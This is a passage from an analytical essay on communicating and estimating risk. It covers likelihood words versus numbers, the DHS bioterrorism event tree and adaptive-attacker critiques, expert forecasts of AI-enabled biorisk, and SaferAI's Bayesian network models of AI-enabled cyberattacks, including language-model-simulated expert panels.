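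Supplying numbers helped, but most answers were still wrong. This seems to be partly because people's opinions about the climate affected how they read the sentences. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print a numerical range beside each likelihood word and to let authors narrow the range where the evidence allows, as in "likely (65%–75%)".

Better definitions of likelihood words can also help. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales that matched each word to the range of probabilities people already took it to mean. Readers understood these scales better than those used by the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council or British defence intelligence.

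*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reexamined the Canadian data and found that good forecasts would lose substantial accuracy in practice if readers applied their own meanings to the analysts' words. It recommends that agencies publish likelihoods as numbers.

### Do numbers mislead officials?

The usual argument for using words is that numbers imply more knowledge than analysts have. A 2007 US estimate on Iraq defended its vague language by saying that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, according to the CIA, but by 2015 its guidance ruled them out. A writer in The Cipher Brief also objects on practical grounds, arguing that the best intelligence often reaches officials in a quick email or phone call, where a seven-point scale is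 cumbersome, and that debates over "likely" and "very likely" add little.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the claim about false rigour on 407 national security officials and 3,017 members of the public. In one scenario, participants considered a raid to rescue hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and that, if so, soldiers were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% in place of those terms.

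Numbers made one group of 199 officials less willing to act, which is the opposite of what we would expect if numbers created an illusion of rigour. Their average support for the raid was 5.33 out of 7 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The public also became more cautious when given numbers. In the other group, 208 officials considered several scenarios, and the overall effect on support for action was too small to distinguish from chance.

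This may be because people can multiply numbers. The chance of bringing the hostages home was 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%, which sounds much worse than "likely" and "very likely". The problem grows as the chain gets longer. Three steps in a risk model that are each "unlikely" in the American sense have a combined probability between 0.8% and 9%.

The second experiment was less favourable to numbers. Officials answered 35 questions about foreign affairs, some using percentages and others using seven likelihood words. Those who used percentages had 14% worse Brier scores because they chose more extreme probabilities. Their answers averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for the others.

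This is the best evidence against numbers, but several findings weaken it. The gap was smaller (6% or 8%) when Friedman and colleagues translated the words into numbers in other ways. It came mainly from the weakest performers and was not significant among people with better than average scores. In the 2025 survey, people who answered in words were clearly overconfident too, as statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time.

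Some officials also worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. The psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this with 5,780 people in five experiments published in 2020, one of which ran on the BBC News website. Giving a range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, if at all. Most of the loss of trust came from vaguer verbal statements of uncertainty. The experiments dealt with facts such as unemployment figures, so a range around the risk of a catastrophe might have a different effect.

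The experiments support publishing a number with a range, perhaps with a word beside it for readers who prefer one. Analysts who use only words can still be overconfident, and their overconfidence is harder to detect. A range such as "between 1% and 20%" also addresses the reasonable worry about false precision better than "unlikely" does, because it shows how little the analyst knows.

### Very small probabilities

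The case for using numbers instead of words is strongest for very low probabilities, which include most estimates of catastrophe. ICD 203 has no term for probabilities below 1%. The IPCC's lowest category covers probabilities from 0 to 1%, so the same term applies to a risk of 1 in 100 and a risk of 1 in a million, although the first is 10,000 times as large.

The same likelihood term can cover very different risks. A core-melt risk of 1 in 100 per reactor-year and one of 1 in 20,000 are both "exceptionally unlikely", but with 400 reactors running, the first would mean four core melts a year on average and the second about one every 50 years. An AI developer that calls a risk "very low" without defining the term gives readers even less information.

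The likelihood word also depends on the period it covers. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year is "exceptionally unlikely" in any one year but only "very unlikely" over a century.

The lowest category on a likelihood scale can also hide errors. In Friedman's survey, statements that officials called "remote" were true 12% of the time. The earlier experiment had assigned the same seven words to equal bands of probability, with "remote" covering anything up to 14%. By that definition 12% is acceptable, but a reader who took "remote" to mean 1 in 1,000 would have been badly misled.

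The Canadian test cannot show how well analysts judge such risks, because the lowest value they could choose above zero was 10%. The correction turned 10% into 0.8%, and when Mandel and Barnes rounded the results to values that the unit already used, 10% became zero. This hardly affected average calibration, but readers concerned about unlikely disasters would have lost a warning.

Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage IPCC authors to give numbers for extreme outcomes where they can, because an improbable outcome may do the most damage. Probability bands that each span a factor of ten, like those Wisakanto and colleagues propose for AI, would distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, but forecasts in the lowest bands would be hard to test. By the rule of three, an agency would need about 3,000 independent forecasts in its lowest category, with none of the events occurring, to show that their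 average probability was below 1 in 1,000.

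## Estimates of bioterrorism risk with and without AI

Most estimates put the yearly risk of a bioterrorist epidemic at around 1% or lower. Words such as "unlikely" are too coarse to be much use for risks this small, so analysts have had to give numbers. They have few past attacks to learn from, and unlike reactor engineers, they have to account for terrorists who can find out about a defence and change their plans. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to measure the risk in 2006, and since 2025 researchers have estimated how much AI might add to it.

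### An event tree with 17 stages

In 2004 a presidential directive ordered regular assessments of biological threats. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, to produce the first one, the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by the number of deaths expected from terrorist attacks using them. DHS then asked for an independent review, which the National Research Council published in 2008 as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*.

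DHS modeled its method, including its event trees, on reactor studies such as NUREG-1150. The tree had 17 stages, according to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies' review. Some stages represented terrorists' decisions and others the government's chances to stop them. Experts supplied a probability for every outcome at every stage, often conditional on earlier outcomes. In theory, the tree for each biological agent could have 350 million paths, based on as few as 5,448 separate probabilities. Many paths ended early, and the largest tree DHS reported had 192,928 scenarios.

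Once terrorists had chosen an agent, a typical scenario had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and would kill tens of thousands of people, so it added a few millionths of a death to the expected total. As in the reactor studies, a computer repeated the calculation with many sets of probabilities, 500 in this case. DHS reported the mean and the 5th and 95th percentiles for each agent.

DHS did not report its results as numbers of deaths, however. It divided each result by the total for all agents, so that the means added up to 1, and did not publish the total. Readers could see that one agent was four times as dangerous as another, but not how dangerous either was. The reviewers pointed out that defences that cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third would not have changed any of the published results.

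The reviewers also found mistakes in the mathematics. If terrorists succeed once, and each further attack succeeds with probability λ until one fails, the expected number of successful attacks is

1 ÷ (1 − λ)

which is 10 when λ is 0.9. The formula in the assessment gave 1.25, and a replacement that Battelle later offered gave 91. DHS (2008) replied that the reviewers had found only one real mistake in the whole assessment and that it had not affected the results. Outsiders could not check this, because DHS had classified the results as well as leaving out the total.

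The reviewers also made a more debatable recommendation, that experts give a single probability for each outcome instead of a range, because only the average affects the result here, as in a Bayesian network. This is correct if the only aim is to rank agents by expected deaths. But single probabilities can't produce the family of risk curves that Paté-Cornell recommended, which would show how far to trust the ranking.

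### The adaptive attacker

The reviewers objected mainly that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like the failure of a pump. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the assessment's estimate of deaths would rise, but the probability of terrorists choosing that agent would stay the same. The probabilities of terrorists' choices would also stay the same if the government strengthened its defences. The reviewers thought the analysis should calculate these probabilities instead of taking them from experts at the start.

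*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008), written by five members of the committee, argues that experts using this method before 11 September 2001 would have given small probabilities to the hijackers' choice of target and weapon, and that multiplying these together would have made the risk look insignificant. The problem is that the method treats a plan as random when somebody chose it because it would work. Multiplying small probabilities is not really a problem in itself, since many small risks can add up to a large one.

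Better-calibrated experts would not solve this, because attackers can respond to the experts' estimates. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work, and picks the middle one. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker responded to it. An attacker who trusted the experts' judgement about which attack would succeed might instead pick the top one, and then any ranking would prove correct.

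Keeping the estimates secret does not remove the difficulty, because the attacker may learn other things that the defender doesn't know. Brown and Cox give a second example with two plans, A and B, which have a 30% and a 60% chance of success. Either would kill a million people. The defender can save 900,000 of them by concentrating on one plan, or 800,000 whichever plan the attacker uses by splitting the budget. These are the expected numbers of lives saved:

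| Defence | Attacker knows only the odds | Attacker can learn whether B would work |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Split between A and B | 480,000 | 576,000 |

An attacker who knows only the odds will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But an attacker who can learn beforehand that B would fail will switch to A in those cases, so the defender should split the budget. The defender's probabilities for success are accurate in both columns, but the better choice depends on how much the attacker can find out.

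The committee advised that DHS should not base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. In the chapter that sets out its proposals, the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, it describes three ways to model the attacker's choice:

- A decision tree drawn from the terrorist's point of view. At each decision the terrorist takes the branch with the highest expected damage, while chance events and the government's actions keep their probabilities.
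- An optimization in three steps. The government chooses its defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the harm with whatever it has already bought. The best defences are those that make the worst attack least harmful.
- A game-theory model in which both sides choose and the damage from each combination of choices is uncertain.

The committee also suggested exercises in which people play the terrorists, as an inexpensive way to find out what planners have overlooked. It accepted that perhaps none of the three models would be adequate alone.

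### The case for keeping the probabilities

DHS replied that its experts had already taken the attackers' reasoning into account. Intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities, and one committee member had defended this approach at a 2007 meeting. DHS also thought it unrealistic to assume that terrorists always know which choice will do the most damage, when the government's own models could not always predict it. A simpler analysis that DHS ran alongside the event tree agreed with 75% to 80% of its priorities. This is mildly reassuring, but both methods relied on expert judgement and could share the same errors.

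Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, developed the reply into a general defence. They express the risk as

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences

and argue that every probability depends on what one currently knows. Analysts can therefore estimate the chance of an attack given today's defences, and estimate it again after the defences change. They concede that it is next to impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, and so recommend showing decision-makers the old estimate beside the new one. They also think no single model is enough.

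Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Steven Bennett had managed the DHS assessment and Gerald Brown had sat on the committee that criticized it. The critics have the better argument about choosing between defences, because re-estimating the probabilities afterwards doesn't help an official who must decide what to buy now. But the committee advised DHS to drop the stage that estimated how often terrorists would attack, so the proposed models show which attack would be worst but not how likely any attack is. A regulator who wants the yearly probability of an epidemic still has to ask someone to estimate P(attack).

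### Asking a panel about AI

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to directly estimate the overall probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and under further assumptions about safeguards.

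| Assumption | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The generalists' results were similar. The safeguards included protection against users who try to trick a model into helping, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. The scenario also required the most capable models to stay proprietary, so that nobody could download them and remove the protections. This partly answers the objection that attackers adapt, since a terrorist could otherwise switch to another AI model when one refuses to help.

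The 95% intervals on the institute's chart show uncertainty about the median, not how much the experts disagreed. A later survey gives a better idea of the disagreement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 skilled forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar event. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, a figure 200 times as large.

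### Testing the steps before the epidemic

Participants also forecast when AI would achieve the virology result in the table, so their accuracy could be checked. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that the median participant did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. The institute then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025.

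This early arrival affects the headline figure. The total probability of an epidemic cannot be lower than the part of it that comes from worlds where AI has the capability:

P(epidemic) ≥ P(capability) × P(epidemic, given the capability)

If the overall risk is 0.3% and the risk given the capability is 1.5%, the probability of the capability can be at most 20%. Group medians need not obey this limit exactly, because each median may come from a different person. The 0.3% estimate therefore only made sense while the capability seemed unlikely to arrive soon. Once it had arrived, the panel's answers implied a risk of about 1.5% for 2028, unless safeguards improved.

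Yet the later panel, which the institute surveyed after August 2025, still gave a median estimate of 0.3%. Its question also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage, which should if anything have raised the estimate. The two panels had different members, so the comparison is not conclusive. But it suggests that people may react more strongly to a capability when they are asked to imagine it than when it arrives.

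Parry and colleagues also asked their panel to predict the result of an experiment. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks. One randomly chosen group had the internet, and the other had the internet and the AI models of mid-2025. These are the percentages who completed all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
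| Median prediction, whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Median prediction, skilled forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other. The 95% interval for the effect of AI therefore runs from a fall of roughly 10 percentage points to a rise of roughly 7. This range includes a small benefit, but not the 15-point rise implied by the panel's medians. Newer models may help more.

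AI did well on the virology test much sooner than the 2025 panel expected, but it helped novices in the laboratory much less than the later panel expected. A decision-maker therefore can't correct the experts' risk estimates by moving them all up or all down. The checks also show that a high test score is weak evidence of practical help to novices, although the 2025 panel raised its risk estimate fivefold on the assumption that AI would achieve such a score.

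After learning the result, 65 of the 77 people answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers also narrowed, but the participants had seen one another's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group. The 15 people who had best predicted the experiment's result began at 0.18% and ended at 0.10%, but 15 people are too few to show that better predictions are associated with lower estimates of risk.

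None of this tests the final probability. Someone could predict every laboratory result correctly and still be badly wrong about how many people want to start an epidemic. Waiting for 2028 won't help much either, because even a decade without such an epidemic would have a 97% chance if the annual risk were 0.3% and an 86% chance if it were 1.5%.

### From a capability test to a risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, divides its estimate into parts that readers can dispute separately. The model covers only individuals and very small groups. Its six inputs are the number of people at each level of scientific training, the share who could make a virus, the share whom other obstacles would still stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.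 Righetti estimated these from past cases of bioterrorism, interviews, a forecasting survey and, where there was no precedent, reference classes from other fields.

The AI scenario starts from results that researchers could measure. In a randomized trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points, and a panel of experts judges AI-assisted plans for an attack to be satisfactory. The changes carry through the model as follows, with 90% ranges in brackets:

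| | Without these AI capabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| The same, according to reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

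The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that people with less training are less likely to attempt an attack. He also assumes that AI would double the rate at which these people try. Unlike the 2006 tree, his model therefore lets attackers respond to a new capability, but he chose the size of that response.

The laboratory experiment provides evidence on one of these inputs. Its interval excludes a rise of 10 percentage points, so the models of mid-2025 probably had not reached that part of Righetti's scenario, although the participants and tasks differed somewhat from those he specifies. The panel gave only a single figure of 1.5%, with no separate inputs that such a result could update. But no experiment can measure the share of capable people who would try. Righetti estimates it at between 1 in 100 million and 3 in 10 million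 a year without AI, depending on training. If those rates are ten times too high, the final risk is also ten times too high.

Six specialists and five skilled forecasters reviewed Righetti's report. Their agreement with him is weaker support than it looks, because his figures may have influenced theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey, so his results are also not fully independent of the institute's work. Righetti notes that two researchers, Bunn and Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions using similar models of nuclear terrorism.

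### What a fivefold increase is worth

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is a fivefold increase in the median, which may not have been expected by any individual expert. Suppose three experts estimate the risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% without AI, and at 1.5%, 0.3% and 2% with it. The median goes from 0.3% to 1.5%, although the individual increases are fifteenfold, none and twofold. An official should therefore ask for both estimates from each expert. It is also unsafe to apply one expert's ratio to another's starting estimate. An expert who thinks the risk is low because few people can make a virus should expect AI to increase it much more than one who thinks it is low because almost nobody wants to make one.

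Even if everyone agreed on the ratio, its importance would depend on the estimate it multiplies. The table multiplies the later panel's lower quartile, median and upper quartile by five, and uses 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the minimum in the 2025 panel's definition.

| Starting risk | Risk with AI | Extra expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.025% | 20 |
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 1,200 |
| 1% | 5% | 4,000 |

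Like the 2006 assessment's results, a ratio published without its starting figure shows only relative risk. Ezell and colleagues are probably right that experts find relative judgements easier than absolute ones. Relative judgements are enough for choosing between two safeguards that cost the same, but not for deciding how much to spend.

The uncertainty does not always change the decision. The 2025 panel estimated that safeguards would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, which would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each, so the safeguards would be worth about $7 billion a year. If all the panel's probabilities are ten times too high, the safeguards would still be worth about $700 million a year. Safeguards that cost $100 million a year would be worth having in either case, but at $3 billion a year they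 would be worth having only if the panel is roughly right.

A fixed limit on risk is harder to apply. If a regulator prohibited any AI model that raised the annual probability of an epidemic to 1%, Righetti's central estimate would fall exactly on the limit, with a range from about a seventh of the limit to 13 times the limit. The result would also depend on whether the regulator used the median or the mean. If 1.0% is the median and the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the formula from the reactor studies gives a mean of about 3%, or three times the limit.

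## A Bayesian network for AI-enabled cyberattacks

Cybercriminals attack companies every day and some victims report their losses, whereas bioterrorist attacks have been rare. Estimates of how much AI adds to cybercrime can therefore start from records of past attacks, much as the builders of the trauma network started from patient data. In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published nine models of AI-enabled attacks, each a Bayesian network. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents the models and their results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which SaferAI hopes to extend to biological weapons and loss of control.

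### From a test score to a yearly loss

The nine scenarios run from an amateur who alters the invoices in a small firm's inbox to a national intelligence agency that steals missile designs. In between come data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that flood a bank's servers with traffic, ransomware, and the sabotage of electricity companies. Each network estimates an expected loss per year from four factors:

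expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team first filled in a baseline for a world where AI gives attackers no real help. It took the figures from security companies, government agencies, police and news reports, and an expert reviewed each model. One scenario concerns ransomware gangs of about ten people who break into small companies through a flaw in a public-facing web application. Its baseline is

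10 gangs × 200 attacks × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

The 6.4% is itself a product. The team used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or taking control of an administrator's account. In the small-company ransomware model, nine of these stages can fail, and the gang must get through all nine. The first three, which are getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%) and gaining higher privileges (70%), already bring the chance down to 21%. In some of the models attackers have more than one way to complete a stage. If either of two independent methods is enough, the chance is

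P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

so methods that work 40% and 30% of the time give 58% together.

The network's only evidence about AI is an AI model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The score is the root node, so no arrows lead into it. Arrows lead from it to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each stage and the damage. The team used two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. Experts estimated what the value of each factor would be if a given task were the hardest that an AI model could reliably do and the attackers had full use of the model.

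Murray and colleagues report results for two levels of AI. The "state of the art" level matches the best scores they knew of in October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The "saturated" level is an AI model that can reliably do all the tasks in both benchmarks. AI has advanced a good deal since October 2025, so the "state of the art" level no longer describes the tools attackers can get.

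The team improvised a way to turn a benchmark score into a "hardest task". The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in a list of 47 that the team had ordered from easiest to hardest with an AI model's help. Those ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as one that could do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The real system had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones. Experts then estimated what criminals could do with the hypothetical system.

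The trauma network supports inference in either direction along its arrows, for instance from a blood reading back to hidden bleeding. SaferAI's networks do not, because, as Murray and colleagues point out, they have too few parameters to give, say, the chance of success at one stage given success at another. They were built to calculate the overall chance of success, and in practice they multiply a long series of uncertain inputs.

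### Fitting curves to experts' ranges

For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage for how confident he or she is that the truth lies between them. The team fits a curve to these answers. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. Numbers of gangs and sums of money have no natural ceiling, so for these it uses a PERT distribution, a beta curve stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b with its peak at m. Its mean is

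(a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

If the most likely number of gangs is 10, but there could be as few as 5 or as many as 60, the mean is 17.5. As in the reactor studies, a long upper tail pulls the mean well above the most likely number.

A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. Using the same expert for every factor in a draw affects the result. If one expert gives each of an attack's five stages a 50% chance of success and another gives each stage 90%, their overall figures are 3% and 59%, which average 31%. If the computer instead picked an expert afresh at each stage, the average chance per stage would be 70% and the overall figure would be 0.7⁵, or 17%. This would nearly halve the estimated risk, because it would mix the second expert's consistently high figures with the first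 expert's lower ones.

The output is a distribution of possible values for the average yearly loss, and its spread shows how unsure the experts are about that average. It does not give the chance that losses in a particular year will exceed, say, $1 billion, though Murray and colleagues accept that decision-makers may want that figure more.

### How errors grow along the chain

Multiplying many stages together makes the result sensitive to small errors. If an attack has five required stages and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. At 90% per stage it succeeds 59% of the time. An expert who overstates every stage by a tenth, and so says 88% where the truth is 80%, inflates the product by

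1.1⁵ − 1 ≈ 61%

Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each of the five estimates is independently too high or too low by about a tenth, the product is typically off by only about 24%. But the errors in SaferAI's networks are unlikely to be independent, because the same people judge every stage using the same two benchmarks. Someone who reads too much into a good Cybench score when estimating the chance of breaking in will probably do the same for moving around the network. If the estimate for each of the nine stages in the ransomware model is a tenth too high, the product is more than twice what it should be.

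Errors in the other three factors can be much bigger, since estimates of attackers, attempts or damage can be several times too high. If all three are double their true values, the estimated loss is eight times too high even if the estimates for the stages are correct.

### The human panel

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They assessed only the scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies. That scenario has ten factors that AI might change, and the team chose five tasks from each benchmark, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, along with ranges and reasons. The experts answered alone, discussed their answers in an online workshop led by skilled forecasters, and then answered again.

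The experts' discussion raised considerations that no benchmark measures. Some experts thought the main obstacle for a new gang was admission to the criminal groups that supply ransomware, one of which had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could reuse old ransomware code without joining a group. Some thought AI would let gangs attack far more often, while others thought more attacks would attract the police.

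The experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some experts also seemed to struggle with the questions. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

The team calculated a "coherence to consensus" score to find out whether the experts knew how uncertain they were. Each expert's score is the rank correlation, across questions, between the width of their range and the distance of their best guess from the group's average. An expert who consistently gives wider ranges when further from the average scores near 1. The nine experts' scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

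This scoring compares the experts with one another and not with what happens, so it doesn't measure calibration. If a stage really succeeds 20% of the time and the panel's estimates cluster around 60%, an expert who correctly gives a narrow range around 20% will score lower than one who gives a narrow range around 60%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the true value. Testing calibration would require questions with known answers, like those Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull put to heart specialists. The experts could estimate, for example, how often a certain kind of intrusion succeeded in a set of closed cases they had not seen.

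### Experts simulated by a language model

The other eight scenarios needed thousands more estimates, and few experts know both AI and cybersecurity. The team therefore obtained the estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it prompted to answer as five different specialists. One human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

To check these answers, the team also ran the simulated experts on the scenario the human panel had covered. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never differed by more than 15%. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%. The human panel's estimate of how much AI raised the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

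Estimates that look similar at each stage can end up far apart because the model multiplies them together. The human panel gave new estimates for five of the attack's stages. If the simulated estimates were 6% lower at all five, the chance of success would be 27% lower. But if the simulated figures for both the number of gangs and the attacks per gang were 70% lower, those two differences alone would make the total 91% lower. Close agreement on the probabilities is therefore only slightly reassuring, because the quantities affect the total more.

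Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues think the simulated totals may be systematically too low, which would affect all eight scenarios that had no human panel.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested simulated experts on a task with known answers. The experts had to estimate one AI system's hidden score on a cybersecurity benchmark from other systems' scores. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while averaging the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of the panels' accuracy disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the systems and benchmarks, so the panels were using knowledge of the systems and not just patterns in the numbers.

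The simulated experts' plausible ranges were much less reliable. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated intervals. SaferAI used a different model and different prompts, but its method depends heavily on ranges. If those ranges are too narrow, the final spread will be too narrow as well, and the mean will be too low wherever a range should have had a long upper tail. Predicting a benchmark score is also easier than predicting how criminals will behave, because language models are trained on a lot of text about other benchmark scores.

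The opinions of five simulated experts are also not independent. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware exercise, specialists simulated by the same language model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round, and by only 0.5 points after they had seen a summary of the group's views. When two different models simulated the same specialist, their estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Using models from several companies would give a better idea of the uncertainty than using one model to simulate every expert.

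The repeat also revealed a badly worded question. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The experts then had to estimate the size of the ransom. Four out of five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, although the question was about victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI. Rerunning the simulated panel was easy, whereas SaferAI would have had to reconvene nine busy people.

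Human panels can disagree with each other, which makes a simulated panel's agreement with one of them less meaningful. In an earlier SaferAI pilot, two groups of experts estimated how likely criminals were to develop working malware with the help of AI models of different abilities. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's simulated panel was only 5 points from one group, so it must have been quite far from the other. If one panel gave 50% for each of five stages and another gave 67%, their overall figures would differ more than fourfold.

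### What the networks estimate

These are the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. Each cell gives the most likely value, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| | AI of October 2025 | AI that can do both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attacks per gang per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of getting in | 66% (18% to 93%) | 77% (25% to 92%) |
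| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 76% (18% to 95%) | 82% (26% to 95%) |
| Expected loss per year | $103 million ($8.8 million to $1.75 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The most likely loss nearly doubles between the two levels, but the top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. The $103 million is not comparable to the baseline of $102 million, so their similarity does not show that the AI of 2025 made no difference. The baseline is the product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose mean is higher.

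AI available in October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for amateur phishing, because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at writing personalised emails and gathering information about their recipients. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. In some, AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

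In the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by a leading state, AI appeared to lower the risk. One reason is that the simulated experts expected AI tools of that time to mislead skilled hackers or slow them down. The other is that the baseline ranges often had long tails, which the simulated experts did not always reproduce. In the earlier example, the number of gangs ranged from 5 to 60, with 10 most likely and a mean of 17.5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess at 10 but narrows the range to between 8 and 13, the mean falls to about 10. The expected loss then falls by 42%, even though no one has judged that there are fewer gangs.

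Murray and colleagues identified this problem. They recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help with "relative and directional analysis", such as deciding which risks to tackle first. That seems too optimistic for the eight simulated scenarios. If a narrower range can turn an increase into a decrease, the direction of a result is unreliable too, and any ranking of the scenarios could change for the same reason.

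### Weak data and missing pieces

The team's baseline data are poor because criminals do not publish their failures and victims often conceal attacks. The available figures also conflict. Two companies that track ransomware found that about 30% of victims pay, while a survey by the security company Sophos found that 56% had paid and got their data back. One source put the average payment across companies of all sizes at about $550,000 and another at $2.73 million. The team published its choices and the reasons for them, so a reader who prefers other figures can redo the calculation.

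To test the expert review, the team altered three of the twelve probabilities in one baseline, along with their justifications, before sending it to a reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This is a good idea that other fields could copy, but one reviewer catching three planted errors is weak evidence that the review would catch smaller mistakes, or mistakes that the reviewer shares with the team.

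The benchmarks fit some of the factors badly. Neither tests the ability to trick people into revealing a password. The network uses Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays, because an AI model good at its cryptography puzzles might help a gang encrypt files more thoroughly. Several experts doubted that they could infer anything about negotiating a ransom from skill at hacking puzzles.

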